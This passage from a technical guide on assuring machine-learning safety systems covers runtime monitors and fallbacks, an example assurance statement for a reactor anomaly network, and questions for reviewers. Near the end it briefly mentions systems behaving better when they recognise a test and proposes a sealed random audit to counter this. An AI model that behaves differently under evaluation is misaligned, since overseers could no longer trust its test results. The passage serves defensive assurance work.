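Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest handling gaps between proved regions with a run-time monitor. If an input is outside every region, the system switches to a fallback, such as a conventional alarm or a human operator. Suppose 1% of reactor readings are outside the regions and the fallback is wrong on at most 1 in 1,000 of them. These readings then add no more than 0.00001 to the failure probability. But the monitor helps only if dangerous readings fall outside the regions. A sensor stuck at normal values produces readings inside a proved region, so the system wouldn't switch to the fallback.

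Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- one checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended limits;
- one compares the image's brightness and three other properties with those of the training images;
- one looks for unusual activity inside the network.

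The study uses measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) to evaluate the monitors. The table's middle columns give shares of all 2,212 test images, and the last column follows from the study's results.

| Monitor | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
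| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors let through about half as many errors, but only by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have let through 12.0%, which is not much worse. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

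They also tested the monitors on artificially degraded images. On images with heavy random noise, the image-property monitor let no errors through because it rejected every image. With one moderate kind of blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the same monitor let through errors on 32.7%. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor can be very good at spotting unusual inputs and still give a false impression of safety. Networks often handle unusual inputs correctly and make mistakes on ordinary ones, so it is better to judge a monitor by the wrong answers it catches.

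False alarms are a bigger problem when real faults are rare. If one reactor reading in 10,000 is abnormal and a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of normal readings, it produces about 100 false alarms for every abnormal reading, and operators may stop taking alarms seriously. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the chance of any false alarm during a run below a chosen limit, as long as the certificate it checks is valid. Engineers can make false alarms early in the run rarer, but the monitor may then take longer to detect a real problem.

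Each switch to the fallback also has a cost. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) works out that switching is worthwhile only when this cost is less than (p₁ − p_f) times the cost of a failure, where p₁ is the network's probability of failure and p_f is the fallback's, which is lower. Suppose that on readings outside the proved regions the network fails 2% of the time and the fallback 0.5%. If a failure costs $100,000, the plant should switch only if using the fallback costs less than $1,500 per reading. A regulator who counts only failures will favour switching even when it costs more than that.

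Even a correct alarm may not prevent a failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated drives that failed even though a monitor was in use and the fallback took over each time. *RESCUE* (2026) recommends evaluating the monitor and the fallback together, since an alarm is useful only while the failure can still be prevented. It also uses the false-alarm rate measured on held-out runs, which can differ from the rate the designers intended.

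### A statement for the reactor network

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) recommends keeping a log of the tests, the reason for each one, and the steps taken to keep test data separate from training data. deVadoss adds that a claim should name the exact version of the system, the fallback, and the date or event that ends the claim. The table gives an example statement along these lines for the reactor network, using the stratified test plan described earlier.

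| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the network, with its current sensors and software. |
| Property | The network labels a reading abnormal when the reactor is in an abnormal state, and normal otherwise. |
| Distribution | Steady operation between January and June, with abnormal states making up 1 in 10,000 readings. |
| Tests | 30,256 normal readings from randomly chosen times and 299 simulated faults, five or six of each of the 50 known kinds. We fixed these numbers beforehand, and the developers had no access to the cases. |
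| Failures | None. |
| Overall result | With 95% confidence, the network mislabels no more than 1 reading in 10,000 (the tolerance). |
| Normal readings | It mislabels at most 0.0099%. |
| Abnormal readings | It mislabels at most 1% on average over the 50 kinds. For any single kind, the tests support a limit of only 39% to 45%. |
| Assumptions | The tests are independent, the simulated faults resemble real ones, and our engineers noticed every wrong label. If abnormal states are actually 1 in 1,000 readings, the overall limit rises to about 1.1 in 10,000. |
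| Untested states | Start-up, shutdown, two faults at once, and any kind of fault not on the list. |
| Fallback | The conventional temperature and pressure alarms stay switched on. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when anyone changes the network, the sensors or the process. |

A plant could instead report that the network was "verified on 30,000 samples". This could mean 30,000 independent readings without a mistake, which support an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure probability. It could also mean 30,000 readings with 30 mistakes, which support a limit of about 0.14%. Or it could mean 300 clean runs of 100 similar readings, which support a limit of about 1% if each run counts as one test. If the developers also trained the network on these readings, the readings support no limit. The phrase also leaves out how many readings were abnormal.

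### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer can find most of the weak points in such a claim with a few questions:

- What counts as a failure, and how did the testers find out the right answer in each case?
- Does the guarantee cover every input in a region, or does it limit how often failures occur? If it covers a region, what share of real operation falls inside?
- Who chose the distribution? deVadoss points out that a developer who wants approval has a reason to declare a mixture with too many easy cases.
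- How many tests came from each kind of abnormal state, and were the faults real or simulated?
- How many times did the developers run the test before the network passed? With 14 independent attempts, a network right at the tolerance has a 51% chance of passing at least once.
- Which assumptions can the samples not check, and how much would the result change if each one were wrong?
- Which failures would do the most harm, and is there a separate limit for them?
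- What takes over when the network is out of its depth, how often does this happen needlessly, and has anyone tested the two together?

deVadoss also proposes a sealed audit, which prevents developers from choosing easy cases and systems from behaving better when they recognise a test. Before the system goes to work, the auditor secretly picks a random selection of the cases it will face. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes the selection without revealing it. After the system has handled the cases, the auditor opens the envelope and checks the selected ones. Because they come from actual use, the system can't tell them apart from the rest. However, someone must be able to establish the right answers afterwards, without the system detecting the checks while it is still working. A sealed audit also contains no more rare states than normal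 operation does, so the reactor would still need its 299 chosen faults.
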